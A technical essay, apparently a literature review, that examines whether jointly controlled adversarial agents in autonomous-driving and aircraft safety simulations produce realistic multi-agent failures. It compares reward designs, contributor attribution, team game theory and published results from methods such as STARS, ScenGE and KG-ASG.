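# Whether jointly controlled adversarial agents yield realistic multi-agent failures

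## What a failure search controls when several agents surround the tested system

Engineers test automated cars and aircraft collision avoidance systems in simulation before putting them into service. In a failure search, an algorithm controls the other cars, pedestrians or aircraft and keeps changing what they do until the tested system fails or the computing time runs out. The result is fairly easy to interpret when the algorithm controls one other car, but when it controls several it can also coordinate their actions, and researchers disagree about how much such failures reveal about real operation.

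Suppose an automated car is driving in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, with a barrier on its right. A van draws level on the left and stays there, and a car behind closes to within a few metres. Then the car ahead brakes hard. The automated car can neither swerve nor brake fully without a collision, and it crashes. Drivers do each of these things every day, but if the van had passed two seconds sooner, the automated car could have moved left. The crash may reveal something about the automated car, or it may be an artefact of the program that moved the other three vehicles.

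The crash may reveal a real weakness in the car, if a competent driver would have noticed the options closing and dropped back early enough to prevent it. Or the squeeze may have happened only because one program chose all three timings, and no ordinary set of drivers would have produced it. The second case is an orchestrated failure, which requires several agents to act in a matched way that the real population would not produce.

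Published methods generate scenes much like this invented one. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) assigns one vehicle to cause the collision and up to two more to support it, in roles such as blocker or pressure from the rear. The supporting vehicles shrink the tested car's escape space but must not hit it themselves. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) shows two selected vehicles narrowing the tested car's corridor until it crashes or comes too close to crashing.

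### The test loop

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives general definitions for the parts of such a test, which are much the same for cars, aircraft and robots. The system under test is the autonomous system whose failures the engineers want to find (driving researchers also call it the ego vehicle). It operates in a simulator among surrounding agents. A disturbance is any quantity the search may set, such as another driver's acceleration, a pilot's command or the wind. A failure is any violation of a stated safety property, such as the requirement that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

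At each time step, the search picks the disturbances, the simulator moves everything forward, the system under test reacts, and the search receives a score. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this loop to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, to look for the most likely path to a failure. The disturbances were the pilots' own flying, except for their responses to the system's instructions. At each step the search chose one random seed that set the commands of every pilot in the encounter, so it controlled all the pilots jointly.

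Testers search for failures because they rarely occur when simulated traffic is left to run. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* that low collision rates leave very few dangerous scenes in recorded driving data. In California's 2020 figures, at least five companies had driven more than 10,000 miles without a disengagement (a handover from the automated system to a human). A simulator that samples ordinary behaviour also produces few failures. Lee and colleagues gave random sampling and their guided search equal computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. Random sampling found no near mid-air collisions at any time limit they tried, while the guided search found more as the limit increased.

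The drawback of guidance is that a search rewarded for causing failures will use whatever the simulator allows, including the timing between agents when there are several. In Lee and colleagues' 100 three-aircraft encounters, 25 of which ended in a near mid-air collision, the same search with the same control over the pilots produced both a conflict that may have been unavoidable and a flaw in the tested system. In the first case, an aircraft had to avoid a second aircraft below it while a third closed from above, and the researchers doubted that any satisfactory way out existed. The flaw appeared in other encounters, where all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the system told all of them to climb at the same rate. The ACAS X developers recognised this as a known problem with a mechanism built for pairs of aircraft, and were working on it.

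Whether a failure is a good result also depends on the task. Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification, which means finding any sequence of disturbances that breaks the safety property, from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. The boxed-in crash is a valid result for falsification, but the other two tasks must also take into account how probable the three drivers' behaviour is.

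### What "joint control" runs together

Joint control, in the broad sense, means that one search or one shared objective determines the behaviour of several surrounding agents. It involves four design choices, and tests can differ on each.

One difference is whether the search optimises all the agents together or one at a time. Lee and colleagues used a single search for all the aircraft. *Challenger* (2025), a system that generates dangerous driving videos, plans one attacking vehicle, feeds the finished scene back in, and plans the next attacker with the earlier ones as part of the environment. In the boxed-in scene, it would fix the van's path before planning the rear car's, so the rear car could exploit the van's path, but the van's path could not be chosen to help the rear car.

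The search also controls what each agent observes when it acts. A central controller can make the rear car close up because the car in front is about to brake, before any brake light comes on. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that an automated car on a real road has no direct access to other road users' intentions or planned manoeuvres and must infer them from motion and context. Human drivers must do the same.

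The attackers' reward also affects which failures the search finds. If every attacker is rewarded when the tested car fails, the easiest plan is to ram it. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two attackers this way in a driving simulator. The tested car failed in 100% of 1,000 episodes, and each attacker also failed in about 98% of them, a result Wachi considered useless for improving the car. Wachi's full method added a personal reward for driving well and arriving promptly, and credited each failure to the attackers that contributed to it. The tested car still failed in 84.5% of episodes, but the attackers' own failure rates dropped to between 3% and 4%. Nie and colleagues combine two rewards for each attacker, one based on how much the tested car's score would recover if that attacker drove normally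 and the other on how much it would recover if all of them did.

The remaining choice concerns the probability model, which states how likely the agents' behaviour is and may or may not treat them as independent of each other. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-attacker*, assume that it may. Given the scene X at the start of the attack, the probability of three vehicles' future paths is then a plain product:

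P(Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ | X) = P(Y₁ | X) × P(Y₂ | X) × P(Y₃ | X)

Nie and colleagues also multiply separate probabilities, but they recompute them at every time step from the current scene. In their model, a driver who sees the van pull alongside can become more or less likely to close up, because the next scene includes the van's new position. The single product over whole paths does not allow this kind of reaction.

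For any given path of the tested car, Mei and colleagues' objective is a product of one factor per attacker, so each attacker's most dangerous path can be chosen independently of the others. The attackers therefore share no plan, even though one program controls them all. Adding attackers still causes more crashes. Against a car that replayed its recorded path and could not react, the attack success rate (the share of generated scenarios in which the system under test fails) rose from 63.54% with one attacker to 90.42% with two. Against a trained driving policy, it rose only from 45.00% to 50.83%, and it levelled off at 54.79% from three attackers on. Some of a group's success comes from having more cars on the road that might hit something, so a high success rate alone does not show that the attackers are coordinating.

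| Design choice | The boxed-in scene at one extreme | The same scene at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Who optimises | One search tunes the timing of all three vehicles together | Three searches each tune one vehicle, and the squeeze appears only if their results happen to fit |
| What each agent observes | The rear car closes up because the lead car is about to brake | The rear car can respond only to motion and brake lights it could see |
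| Reward | All three score when the tested car crashes, even if they crash too | Each vehicle loses score for its own collisions and delays, so pointless braking is costly |
| Probability model | The model multiplies three separate probabilities | The model rates the three manoeuvres as a set, for example as likelier when debris lies ahead |

### Training together and acting apart

Many multi-agent methods use centralised training with decentralised execution, which falls between full central control and full independence. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) compares the three approaches. Under fully central control, each agent's action can depend on what every agent observes, during both training and testing. Under fully decentralised learning, each agent learns separately. In centralised training with decentralised execution, training can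 use any available information, including the other agents' policies and parts of the state that no agent can observe. Once training ends, each agent acts only on its own history of observations.

A common way to train agents jointly is with a centralised critic, which estimates expected future reward from the observations and actions of all agents. Training uses these estimates to update each agent's separate policy, and the trained agents then act without the critic. Wachi trained the attackers this way.

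Agents that act separately can still conspire, because training may already have fitted their policies to one another. If the lead car usually brakes shortly after the van draws level, training can shape the rear car's policy so that it closes up when the van appears. The van's position then works as a signal, and no agent has to send a message. Amato traces this idea to work on team decisions from the 1950s, in which one derives a solution for the team and then gives each member a part. Adversaries are independent in the strict sense only if they share no plan or signal.

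How much decentralised execution restricts the agents depends on what they can observe. Amato notes that if every agent sees the full state, a central policy divides trivially into one piece per agent. Wachi's driving experiment assumed that all agents observed the true state at every time step. Its attackers acted separately, but they had enough information to box in a car as tightly as a central controller could. The personal reward and the way training assigned credit restrained them instead.

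### Three senses of realism

Ding and colleagues treat fidelity as a basic requirement, since it is of little use for a car to pass difficult tests that could never arise in traffic. But "could arise" is vague, and a scene can be realistic in one sense and not in another.

The weakest sense of "realistic" is physically possible. Vehicles have limited grip and acceleration, and they cannot pass through each other. Wang and colleagues discard scenes that break such limits or violate road and signal rules. Against a replayed car, their attack success rate was 92.60% without these constraints and 92.40% with both the rule and physical constraints. The constraints barely lowered the success rate, so passing them is weak evidence that a scene is likely.

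A stronger sense of realism requires each agent's behaviour to be probable under its marginal distribution, which describes that agent alone. Mei and colleagues check realism at about this level when they compare the attackers' accelerations with those in real traffic and count abnormal jerks. This check is sensible, but the boxed-in scene could easily pass it because each vehicle's behaviour looks normal on its own.

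The scene may be improbable under the joint distribution, which describes all the agents at once, including how they depend on each other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three manoeuvres has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring within a given few seconds. If the drivers act independently, all three coincide on average once in a million such periods. If debris on the road prompts all three, the probability could be far higher, though never above 1 in 100. If drivers tend to give way when they see a neighbour hemmed in, it could be lower than one in a million. Multiplying the marginal probabilities can therefore give a result that is too low or too high. An orchestrated failure is a scene in which each agent's behaviour looks plausible on its own but the combination has almost no probability under the joint distribution.

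Nie and colleagues' results suggest that pushing for a group attack can reduce realism. Forcing two attackers into every scene could increase the stress on the tested car, but it made the generated traffic less realistic. When a trained component added the second attacker only where it was likely to make the attack more severe, most of the effect remained and paired attacks were rare.

Researchers have taken three positions on how to control the surrounding agents. Some would control them jointly, because certain dangerous situations need several parties and a search that moves one agent at a time may never reach them. Others would limit coordination by restricting what the adversaries observe, share or gain, so that if they do squeeze the tested system, the squeeze was not scripted. A third group would keep joint control and use a probability model to rank the failures, on the view that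 a crash requiring improbable coordination should rank below a more ordinary one.

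## The case for controlling the surrounding agents together

Some faults need several agents to trigger them. The ACAS X coordination flaw appeared only when three aircraft received conflicting messages, so a search with a single intruder would have missed it however long it ran. Similarly, a car may handle sudden braking ahead by moving left, and a neighbour on the left by slowing gently, yet have no good response when both happen at once. Supporters of joint control can also argue that an implausible failure does less harm than a missed one, because an engineer can inspect and discard it.

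This argument shows that a test needs several agents, but not that one controller must steer them, since adversaries working separately might find the same combination by chance. A small game quantifies what they lose by working separately.

### The escape-gap game

An automated car has to leave its lane through a gap on the left or a gap on the right. Each of k blockers goes to one side, and a gap closes only if all k go there, as when one vehicle must fill the front of a space and another the rear. The car and the blockers all move at the same moment, so none of them sees another's choice. The car does know how often each blocker goes left, and it picks the gap that they close less often. The blockers therefore need a method that works against either choice.

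Suppose the blockers can all see a coin flip that the car cannot. On heads they all go left, and on tails they all go right. Whichever gap the car picks, they close it half the time. They cannot guarantee more, because the probabilities that all go left and that all go right add up to at most 1, so one of them is at most 1/2.

Now take the coin away, so that blocker i goes left with probability pᵢ independently of the others. The left gap closes with probability L and the right gap with probability R:

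L = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

R = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

The car picks the gap with the smaller probability, so the blockers are guaranteed only the smaller of L and R. L × R is a product of k terms of the form pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), each at most 1/4, so L × R is at most (1/4)ᵏ. The smaller of two probabilities is at most the square root of their product, so the blockers are guaranteed at most (1/2)ᵏ. They reach this bound if each flips its own fair coin, because L and R then both equal (1/2)ᵏ.

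The shared coin raises the success rate from 1/8 to 1/2 with three blockers and from 1/32 to 1/2 with five. The blockers can share a coin without sending messages. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, points out that teammates who have agreed on a set of plans beforehand can use a common clock to pick the same one. In a simulator, agents that all observe the time step have such a clock.

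Road users rarely all share one signal, but two of them may see the same brake light. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) solves a version of the game with three blockers in which each pair shares a random number between 0 and 1 that the third cannot see, so each blocker sees two of the three numbers. The best method is to go left if both are at least some threshold α, and right otherwise. All three go left when every number is at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. All three go right when at least two numbers fall below α, which has probability 3α² − 2α³. These probabilities are equal at α ≈ 0.347, where the blockers succeed with probability about 0.278. That is more than double the 1/8 they get by choosing independently, but well short of the 1/2 they get when all three share one signal.

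### What correlation is worth in other games

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies games in which a team whose members all receive the same payoff faces a single opponent. The escape-gap game is one of these. The members may agree in advance on how often each will take each action, but each must then draw its action independently. The team-maxmin value is the most that such a team can guarantee, which is (1/2)ᵏ in the escape-gap game. Von Stengel and Koller proved that a team strategy reaching this value always forms part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own, and that no Nash equilibrium gives the team more.

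Later papers measured how far this value falls short of what a fully coordinated team could get. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, use the ratio of the two, which they call the price of uncorrelation. They proved that with k teammates and m actions each, the ratio never exceeds mᵏ⁻¹. Their worst case is the escape-gap game with m gaps, where the blockers succeed 1/m of the time with a shared signal and (1/m)ᵏ of the time without one. Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, use the difference instead. For two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, they put the loss from acting independently at 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ. The escape-gap game with two gaps has exactly this loss if a closed gap scores 1 and an escape scores −1.

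This game is thus the most favourable example available for joint control. Basilico and colleagues also generated random games, 100 for each combination of players and actions. With two teammates and many actions, coordinated teams did only about 1.15 times as well as independent ones, and the ratio stayed close to 1 even with four teammates. One exception was a family of games modelled on price competition between firms, where coordination seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew. Independent blockers do so badly in the escape-gap game because a partly closed gap earns them nothing. In traffic, a half-closed gap still makes the tested car's task harder, so the benefit of coordination probably lies between those seen in the escape-gap game and the random games, and varies with the road.

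### When the blockers can see or learn the choice

The blockers don't need the shared coin if they can see which gap the car has chosen before they move, because they can all go to that gap and succeed every time.

The coin also doesn't help when the car's habits are fixed and the blockers know them. If the car goes right 70% of the time, every blocker should always go right, and they succeed 70% of the time without any signal. In the two-gap game, choosing the car's more likely gap always gives them at least a 1/2 chance of success, as Brice and colleagues and Farina both note. Simulation tests usually fit this case, because the car's policy is fixed and a search can learn its habits over many runs. *ScenePilot* (2026), for example, trains one policy that chooses a joint action for all the surrounding agents while the tested driving policy stays fixed. The coin helps again when developers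 retrain the car against the blockers, because the car can then learn which gap they neglect.

Against a fixed car, the remaining advantage of joint control is that it makes failures easier to find. Suppose the car always goes right, two blockers both start on the left, and both must be on the right to close the gap. A search that moves one blocker at a time scores zero before and after each move, so it has no sign that it is getting closer. A search that moves both finds the failure. Basilico and colleagues use the same position to prove that a team can be stuck at zero in a Nash equilibrium even though its members could guarantee themselves an expected score of 1/4 by planning together.

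Assigning credit is a related problem. If three blockers go to a gap that two can close, removing any one of them makes no difference, so a reward based on individual contribution gives all three nothing. This is one reason to combine individual and group rewards, as Nie and colleagues do. They note that a partner may look weak alone but still be critical when working with the main attacker.

Once joint training has found the plan, each blocker can carry it out alone, because the plan is just to go right. The strongest part of the case therefore supports training the agents together, which centralised training with decentralised execution already does without a controller steering every agent during the test.

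### How much groups add in driving tests

An early experiment on cars used this arrangement. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) presents a test framework called STARS, in which all the attackers run the same neural network and each feeds it only its own observations. Each attacker observes the positions and velocities of the five closest vehicles. At each step it can speed up, slow down, change lane to either side or do nothing.

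The attackers earn 10 points when the tested car collides with any vehicle, including one that is not an attacker. An attacker loses 10.5 points when it changes lane or accelerates or brakes beyond a set limit, so the penalty for a single harsh move is larger than the reward for a crash. The researchers want the tested car to commit the error, and they hold it responsible for the resulting crashes. They considered Wachi's personal driving reward too restrictive for attackers to learn to cooperate.

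The researchers tested four driving policies on a four-lane highway, at a merge and at a roundabout. Two of them, value iteration and robust value iteration, use dynamic programming to find the best action for each state of a simplified model of the road. The other two, D3QN and PPO, were trained with reinforcement learning. In the one-attacker runs, they replaced an attacker with an ordinary background car, so emptier roads do not explain the lower rates.

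The table gives their attack success rates in percent. The last column is a rough baseline for three attackers that do not cooperate. It assumes each one independently causes a crash with the same probability r as the lone attacker, which gives 1 − (1 − r)³.

| Road | Tested policy | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 3 separate chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Value iteration | 47.88 | 76.08 | 72.75 | 85.8 |
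| Highway | Robust value iteration | 47.06 | 74.55 | 85.49 | 85.2 |
| Highway | PPO | 1.86 | 2.32 | 3.67 | 5.5 |
| Highway | D3QN | 13.64 | 27.75 | 58.24 | 35.6 |
| Merge | Value iteration | 20.20 | 77.18 | 87.98 | 49.2 |
| Merge | Robust value iteration | 32.30 | 81.41 | 90.33 | 69.0 |
| Merge | PPO | 0 | 3.23 | 4.21 | 0 |
| Merge | D3QN | 6.84 | 13.03 | 30.99 | 19.1 |
| Roundabout | Value iteration | 12.56 | 19.78 | 25.59 | 33.1 |
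| Roundabout | Robust value iteration | 13.11 | 27.81 | 27.00 | 34.4 |
| Roundabout | PPO | 1.58 | 9.66 | 11.3 | 4.7 |
| Roundabout | D3QN | 8.55 | 7.31 | 20.75 | 23.5 |

Adding attackers usually raised the crash rate, with three exceptions. A third attacker lowered it from 76.08% to 72.75% against value iteration on the highway, and from 27.81% to 27.00% against robust value iteration at the roundabout. Against D3QN at the roundabout, a second attacker lowered it from 8.55% to 7.31%, but a third raised it to 20.75%.

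The results are more mixed when compared with the yardstick of separate chances. Three attackers clearly beat it in six of the twelve rows, including all four at the merge. On the highway only the D3QN row stands out, and two attackers did little better there than two separate chances would (27.75% against about 25.4%). Against robust value iteration on the highway, the measured rate for three attackers is almost exactly what separate chances would give. Liu, Mu and colleagues report that an attacker can cause trouble for the two planning-based policies just by driving close to them in an adjacent lane, so teamwork has little to add there. The yardstick is crude, since the attackers' chances overlap in a real scene and training a group also changes how each member behaves. Still, the comparison suggests that cooperation helped mainly on one type of road.

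The merge also gives the clearest example of a fault that a lone adversary misses. A single attacker never made the PPO car crash there, while two attackers did in 3.23% of tests. In one such trap, used against D3QN, an attacker on the main road holds a steady distance ahead of the tested car while another on the slip road adjusts its speed and joins at the right moment. The tested car responds by changing lane, and if another vehicle is slightly behind it in that lane, the two collide. On the highway, one attacker drove in front of the D3QN car and another beside it, and the D3QN car crashed while trying to overtake between them. All four policies were research policies in a simple simulator, so the crash rates may not carry over to a commercial system.

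### Background traffic as accomplices

Other methods give one agent the main role and use the surrounding traffic to help it. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents one called ScenGE. A language model first invents a single hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, using a small library of traffic regulations, driving-test questions and common pre-crash situations. The system then adds ten background vehicles in the CARLA driving simulator and records how they would normally move.

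ScenGE next ranks the background vehicles by how strongly their movements relate to those of the tested car and the main adversary, and alters the paths of the top four across 60% of their length. A single objective for all four moves each vehicle closer to the tested car, which reduces that car's room to manoeuvre, and towards the line of sight between the car and the adversary, which hides the adversary. The objective also discourages jerky motion. In one example, a vehicle occupies the adjacent lane while another blocks the view of the pedestrian.

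Across eight types of traffic situation and three driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, the tested car collided in 82.0% of scenes, compared with 75.1% for ChatScene, the best earlier method in the comparison. When the researchers varied the number of altered vehicles, the collision rate was 80.3% with two, 82% with four and 78.1% with six. They suspect that six vehicles get in each other's way and produce disorder that the tested car can easily avoid, perhaps because it starts driving cautiously. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that adding coordinated agents always makes the test harder.

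These figures start at two collaborators, so they do not show how much the main adversary achieved alone. A separate test of LMDrive, a driving system built on a large language model, comes closer to showing this. Its average driving score fell from 87.7 on harmless routes to 83.7 with the single adversary and 80.4 with the altered traffic added. Scores in each of the two hazardous conditions had a spread of about 5 points, which is larger than the 3.3-point difference between their averages.

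During the test, the altered vehicles replay fixed paths. In Farina's terms, they agree on a plan before play and cannot change it. They cannot follow a car that dodges, and they will not brake or give way as a driver would. Some of the collisions may therefore come from the fixed paths rather than from how cleverly the vehicles squeeze the car. However, thirty licensed drivers rated the scenes as plausible.

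Liu, Guo and colleagues also staged two of the hazards with a real automated vehicle on a closed road, 15 times each. The vehicle failed to react in time to an emerging pedestrian in 73.3% of trials, and failed to change its path for an accelerating scooter in 60%. A single moving road user caused the danger in each case, so the trials are better evidence for the hazards ScenGE generates than for its joint control of several agents.

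### Cooperative attackers in 2026

Deliberate cooperation can also fool a car's perception. In *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), one simulated pedestrian in a shirt with a hidden stop-sign pattern never stopped the car in ten runs, while two walking together, each wearing half the pattern, stopped it in up to 50% of runs.

*ScenePilot* partly addresses the worry that a central controller will simply trap the car. Its single policy receives two signals at each step, one for the risk to the tested car and one for physical feasibility. Training steers the policy away from impossible collisions and towards situations that are physically feasible but that the tested driving policy can't handle. This restricts the situations that result from the coordination, but not how the agents coordinate.

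Nie and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of whether cooperative attackers find weaknesses beyond those of the car they trained against. They trained attackers against one motion planner, the component that decides a car's path, and then used them as traffic for seven planners of different designs. The average driving score fell from 70.24 in ordinary traffic to 67.46 with the attackers, and every planner lost points. Most of the loss came from slower progress and shorter times to a potential collision. Each planner's collision-avoidance score changed by less than two points, and two planners' scores improved. Attackers under these realism limits seem to have obstructed the cars much more often than they caused them to crash.

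That comparison uses normal traffic as the baseline, so it does not show how much the second attacker contributed. Nie and colleagues tested this separately and found that paired attacks worsened a planner's worst outcomes more than single attacks did. They also retrained the original planner against a mixture of single and paired attacks, which raised its score by 2.10 points on InterPlan, a benchmark of driving scenes with heavy interaction, and by 5.81 points on a version made up of rare situations. Their attackers did not generate the benchmark, so these gains suggest that at least some of the weaknesses the attackers exposed also matter elsewhere. Because the training mixed both kinds of attack, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the pairs.

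## The case for limiting coordination between adversaries

Adversaries rewarded only when the tested car fails tend to drive straight at it. In Wachi's baseline experiment, two attackers did this, and the tested car failed in all 1,000 episodes. The car followed a set route and kept its distance from the nearest vehicle. No rule of that kind can protect it from two cars trying to hit it, so the crashes revealed no flaw that Wachi could repair.

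Discarding such crashes, as supporters of joint control may suggest, works only when they are a small share of the results. If every episode ends in a pile-up, nothing is left to study, and further search cannot raise the score because it is already at the maximum. A subtler failure, such as the tested car misjudging a gap, scores no higher than ramming and is harder to learn, so the search produces easy crashes instead of informative ones.

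These scenes also do harm in training. Liu, Mu and colleagues warn that a car trained on scenes that wrongly blame it will drive too cautiously. A collision count doesn't help to sort the scenes because, as Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, it mixes the system's own mistakes with impossible manoeuvres by the adversary and encounters that no human driver could have survived. *DynNPC* (2024) traces some violations reported by earlier testing tools to unreasonable behaviour by the surrounding vehicles, such as running into the back of the tested car after it has stopped.

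### Giving each adversary something to lose

Wachi's remedy, a method called FAILMAKER-ADVRL, pays each adversary for driving well as well as for causing a failure. At each time step, adversary i receives

rᵢ = (personal reward)ᵢ + α × (adversarial reward)ᵢ

In the driving experiment, an adversary's personal reward was higher the closer it kept to the middle of the road and the sooner it reached its destination. Its total reward is this personal reward plus α times the adversarial reward. An adversary can still drive unnaturally, but if a pointless emergency stop reduces its personal reward by 2 units, stopping increases its total reward only when α times the extra adversarial reward exceeds 2.

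This alone produced adversaries that hardly attacked. The tested car rarely fails, and the adversaries learn of a failure only when the episode ends, so they get little guidance on how to cause one. To help them learn, Wachi spread the reward for each failure over the episode, with more for the moments when an adversary was close to the tested car. Only the adversaries that contributed to the failure receive this reward. The method also draws a set share of its training examples from failed episodes, so that the far more common successful ones don't dominate training.

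The table shows how often the tested car and the adversaries failed, in percent of 1,000 episodes on a simulated two-lane coast road. A very late arrival also counted as a failure of the tested car, so these are not pure crash rates.

| What the adversaries' training included | Tested car, one adversary | Tested car, two adversaries | The two adversaries themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only (ordinary drivers) | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 and 2.0 |
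| Adversarial reward only | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 and 98.2 |
| Both rewards | 5.4 | 6.9 | 2.5 and 2.9 |
| Both, with reward spread over the episode | 42.3 | 56.7 | 1.7 and 2.1 |
| The same, paying contributors only | 65.6 | 69.2 | 3.1 and 3.3 |
| Full method | 78.1 | 84.5 | 3.2 and 3.4 |

The full method's adversaries failed only slightly more often than ordinary drivers, but the tested car failed about sixteen times as often as it did among ordinary drivers. In one case, an adversary caused the tested car to hit a rock, though the adversary touched nothing. A crash like that is much more useful to a developer than one in which an adversary rams the tested car.

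The second adversary added little, however. Two independent adversaries, each with a 78.1% chance of success, would have succeeded in about 95% of episodes, but the measured rate was 84.5%. The table also leaves some doubt about why the method works. Rewarding only the adversaries that contributed raised the rate from 56.7% to 69.2% with two adversaries. The same change raised it from 42.3% to 65.6% with one adversary, even though there is no other adversary to exclude. Some of the improvement probably had another cause, perhaps variation between training runs.

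### Re-running a crash with fewer vehicles

To find the contributors, Wachi re-runs the failed episode with the same random numbers but fewer adversaries. The tested car first meets each adversary alone, and any adversary that can still make it fail is a class 1 contributor. Wachi then tests the remaining adversaries in pairs. If a pair causes a failure, both members are class 2 contributors. The process continues with larger groups up to a chosen size K.

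Wachi designed the procedure to share out rewards, but it also measures how much coordination a crash needs. In the boxed-in example, the tested car has a van on its left, a car close behind and a car braking ahead. If only the braking car is present, the tested car can brake or change lane. With the van added, it can still brake fully, and with only the rear car added, it can still move left. Without the braking car, the van and the rear car give it no reason to brake or change lane. Every run with only one or two of these vehicles ends safely, so this is a class 3 failure. If the braking car alone had been enough to cause the crash, the other two would not have been needed, even though the same program was steering them.

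The class also affects what the adversaries learn. In a simpler experiment with moving dots, Wachi gave class k contributors a weight of 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, so a lone contributor counted for 1 and each member of a pair for 0.9. A much smaller weight would push the adversaries towards failures they can cause alone, but Wachi advises against this because the adversaries then start to get in each other's way. The limit K is a stricter restraint. With three dots, Wachi checked only single adversaries and pairs, so a failure that needed all three would have earned no adversarial reward.

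The re-runs take little compute for a few vehicles but much more for many. Checking every group of size k among N adversaries takes "N choose k" simulations. With 10 adversaries, checking groups of up to three takes at most 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 runs per failure. With 30 it takes up to 4,525, and with 50 up to 20,875. Wachi argues that a small maximum group size K is enough in practice because traffic accidents usually involve only a few cars.

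Software engineers use a similar procedure that takes fewer runs, called delta debugging, which cuts a failing test down to a minimal part that still produces the same failure. For a crash, it could remove vehicles one at a time and leave each out if the crash still happens. One pass takes one run per vehicle, though it may miss a smaller group that would also cause the crash. The idea has had little use in this field so far. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists two studies that reduce a driving scene to the elements needed to reproduce a failure.

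Removing vehicles can mislead in several ways. A trained adversary may respond to the vehicle that has gone. If the rear car learned to close up whenever a van appears, it will stay back in a run without the van, and the safe outcome will partly reflect its changed behaviour. Nie and colleagues avoid empty spaces in the traffic by switching an attacker back to ordinary driving and leaving it in the scene. They then compute what they call the pair gain:

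pair gain = (tested car's score against the main attacker alone) − (its score against both attackers)

A positive gain means the second attacker made things worse for the tested car. The trained component decides whether to add the second attacker by predicting from the scene whether the gain will be positive, which avoids a new set of re-runs for every scene. But it learns only the sign of the gain, so it treats a slightly worse outcome and a crash alike.

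Simulations can also give different results for the same test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses this problem for machines controlled by software. Suppose a pair of adversaries causes a crash in half of all runs and one of them alone causes it in a fifth. Re-running the test once with only that adversary would label it a class 1 contributor one time in five and miss its effect the other four times. Fixing the random numbers, as Wachi does, makes the result repeatable, but the result still reflects only one draw.

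The class gives the number of vehicles that had to take part in a crash, but even a perfect count would not establish how likely the crash is. A class 1 crash may be implausible, as when one car swerves into oncoming traffic to hit the tested car, while a class 3 crash may be fairly ordinary if debris made all three drivers react. The number is still a reason to look harder at the scene.

### Whether personal rewards hide useful failures

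Liu, Mu and colleagues argue that the personal reward hinders cooperation and rules out many failures that are the car's fault. They add that Wachi tested only simple rule-based cars in a simple environment and showed no collaboration between adversaries.

Wachi's figures support the last point, since the second adversary added less than a second separate attempt would have. But they don't show that the reward prevented collaboration, because one adversary already caused a failure in 78.1% of episodes, leaving a partner little to add. A harder system would have been a better test, and Liu, Mu and colleagues did get better results from groups on some roads. However, they did not run Wachi's method against the same cars, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference came from the reward and how much from the road and the tested policy.

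Their own method also limits individual behaviour, by penalising lane changes and harsh acceleration or braking. The disagreement is therefore over how much restraint to use and which behaviour to penalise. A reward for prompt arrival would discourage the van from sitting beside a slower car, which the boxed-in scene requires. A penalty on harsh moves would not affect the van, since it only has to hold its lane and speed. Real drivers do sometimes sit beside slower cars, so a strict reward for progress could rule out a plausible failure. The penalty on harsh moves could rule out others, because real drivers also change lane abruptly.

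Both rewards are calculated separately for each adversary. If three adversaries box in the tested car while each drives acceptably, neither reward penalizes them for coordinating their timing. Personal rewards are effective against mass ramming but much weaker against coordinated failures made up of ordinary manoeuvres.

### One collider and two helpers

Wang and colleagues limit coordination between the vehicles. In their system, KG-ASG, a language model fine-tuned on structured descriptions of collisions uses the scene to choose a type of crash to aim for, a primary adversary, and at most two supporting vehicles. Another component chooses each vehicle's path from a set of 32 candidates, starting with the primary adversary's and then looking for supporting paths that suit it.

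The system rejects any scene in which a supporting vehicle makes contact with the tested car, just as it rejects scenes that fail its rule and physical checks. An engineer who looks at a crash then knows which vehicle to study.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with a variant that could also use three vehicles but had neither the trained language model nor the ban on contact. The tested car replayed a recorded path in both cases. The variant succeeded in 93.0% of scenes, but more than one vehicle collided in 43.6% of its scenes. The full method succeeded in 92.6% and had no multiple collisions, so on these figures restraint prevents them with little loss of attack success.

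The zero confirms that the filter works, but it is no evidence that the remaining scenes are realistic, because the system discards every scene that would have raised the figure. The comparison also varies both the language model and the filter, though intermediate versions help separate their effects. Wang and colleagues call an attack valid if the primary adversary alone causes the collision and no vehicle breaks a road or signal rule. With the language model assigning the roles, 84.2% of scenes were valid attacks. When the system also used the roles to choose paths, the share fell to 68.8%, because supporting vehicles moved into the conflict area and collided too. It rose to 92.2% only after the researchers added the ban on contact and the other checks. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the filter.

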